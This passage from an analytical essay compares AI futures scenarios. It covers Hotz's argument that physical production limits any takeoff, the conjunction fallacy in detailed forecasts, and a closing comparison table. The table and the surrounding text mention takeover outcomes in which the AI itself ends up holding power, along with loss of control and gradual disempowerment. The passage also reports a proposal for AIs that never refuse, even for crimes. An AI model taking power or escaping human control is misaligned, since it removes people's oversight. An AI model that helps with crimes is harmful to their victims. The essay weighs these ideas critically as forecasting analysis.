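George Hotz, the founder of the driver-assistance company comma, thinks such scenarios greatly overrate intelligence. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (2026), he says he expected a hard takeoff until he had to ship a physical product. He points out that suppliers send the wrong part, chips warp in the oven, and a ship from China takes three weeks however intelligent its passengers are. Making a chip takes three months, even with little human involvement. He also asks whether anyone has considered how barnacles would affect the ocean data centre pictured in *AI 2040*.

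His point is strongest where each attempt depends on the last. If a new chip needs 20 rounds of manufacture and testing at three months each, it takes five years, and a faster thinker can shorten that only by needing fewer rounds. But a three-month process doesn't limit how many chips a factory can have in production at once, and many factories can work in parallel. Building the factories takes years, which is a serious problem for an economy that doubles annually, as in *AI 2040*, but a smaller one for the explosion in *AI 2027*, which comes mostly from better software on existing chips. The weak-link model similarly implies that whatever remains slow limits the whole economy.

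Hotz also objects to the proposed international system, which he expects to become an autocracy that confiscates people's graphics cards. He wants everyone to own a local AI that never refuses a request, even for help with a crime. That would spread power more widely than any of the other proposals, but it offers no protection against Joy's lone attacker with an engineered disease. A robot industry that doubled within months would refute Hotz's view of production, but not his case for owning one's AI, which is about freedom.

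### Why a detailed story seems likelier

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave a probability about three times as high, even though an invasion followed by a break can't be more likely than a break alone. The invasion gave them a reason to find the break believable.

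AI researchers gave higher estimates of the chance of a catastrophe when the survey question named a cause. The stolen model and the committee meeting in *AI 2027* may likewise make its scenario seem more likely to readers, although each of those details could turn out wrong. The story's two endings also make it easy to forget other futures, such as a slow loss of influence or decades of ordinary adoption. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland acknowledges that vague claims are more likely to be true, but says that working through a specific case is useful even if that case is unlikely.

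An unlikely story can still illustrate a likely kind of outcome. If people could lose control of AI in 40 mutually exclusive ways, each with a 1% chance, any particular one would be unlikely, but the total risk would be 40%. A wrong date or a Chinese merger that didn't happen therefore does little to refute the general fear behind *AI 2027*, just as correct revenue figures do little to confirm it.

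Detail also makes forecasts easier to check. The AI Futures Project could grade its work because it had given numbers, while much of Altman's essay is too vague to be proved wrong. The table compares only the claims on which each scenario depends.

| Scenario | Mechanism | Speed | Who holds power at the end | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Millions of AI researchers make discoveries within physical limits | 50–100 years of biology in 5–10 | A coalition of democracies, if it wins the race | Biology at its old pace ten years after such AI arrives, or a century's progress in months |
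| Altman | AI research, investment and robots reinforce one another | Gradual for those living through it | Widely shared, if companies choose to share it | A sudden break, a catastrophe or one company in control |
| *AI 2027* | AI automates coding, then AI research, during a race with China | Under a year from automated coding to superintelligence | The AI itself or a small committee | Automated research without a sharp acceleration |
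| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions stop needing people | Years to decades | Perhaps nobody; institutions that run on AI | Citizens who keep real influence after most work is automated |
| Normal technology | Organizations adopt AI slowly and supervise it | Decades | People and existing institutions | Rapid, largely unsupervised use in critical work |
| *AI 2040* | The US and China verify each other's limits on AI | Superintelligence delayed from 2030 to 2040 | Governments, with aligned AI as a final safeguard | Dangerous AI trained on a few hidden chips |
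| Hotz | Factories, shipping and faulty parts set the pace | No hard takeoff | Individuals who own their AI, if governments allow it | Physical production that doubles within months |
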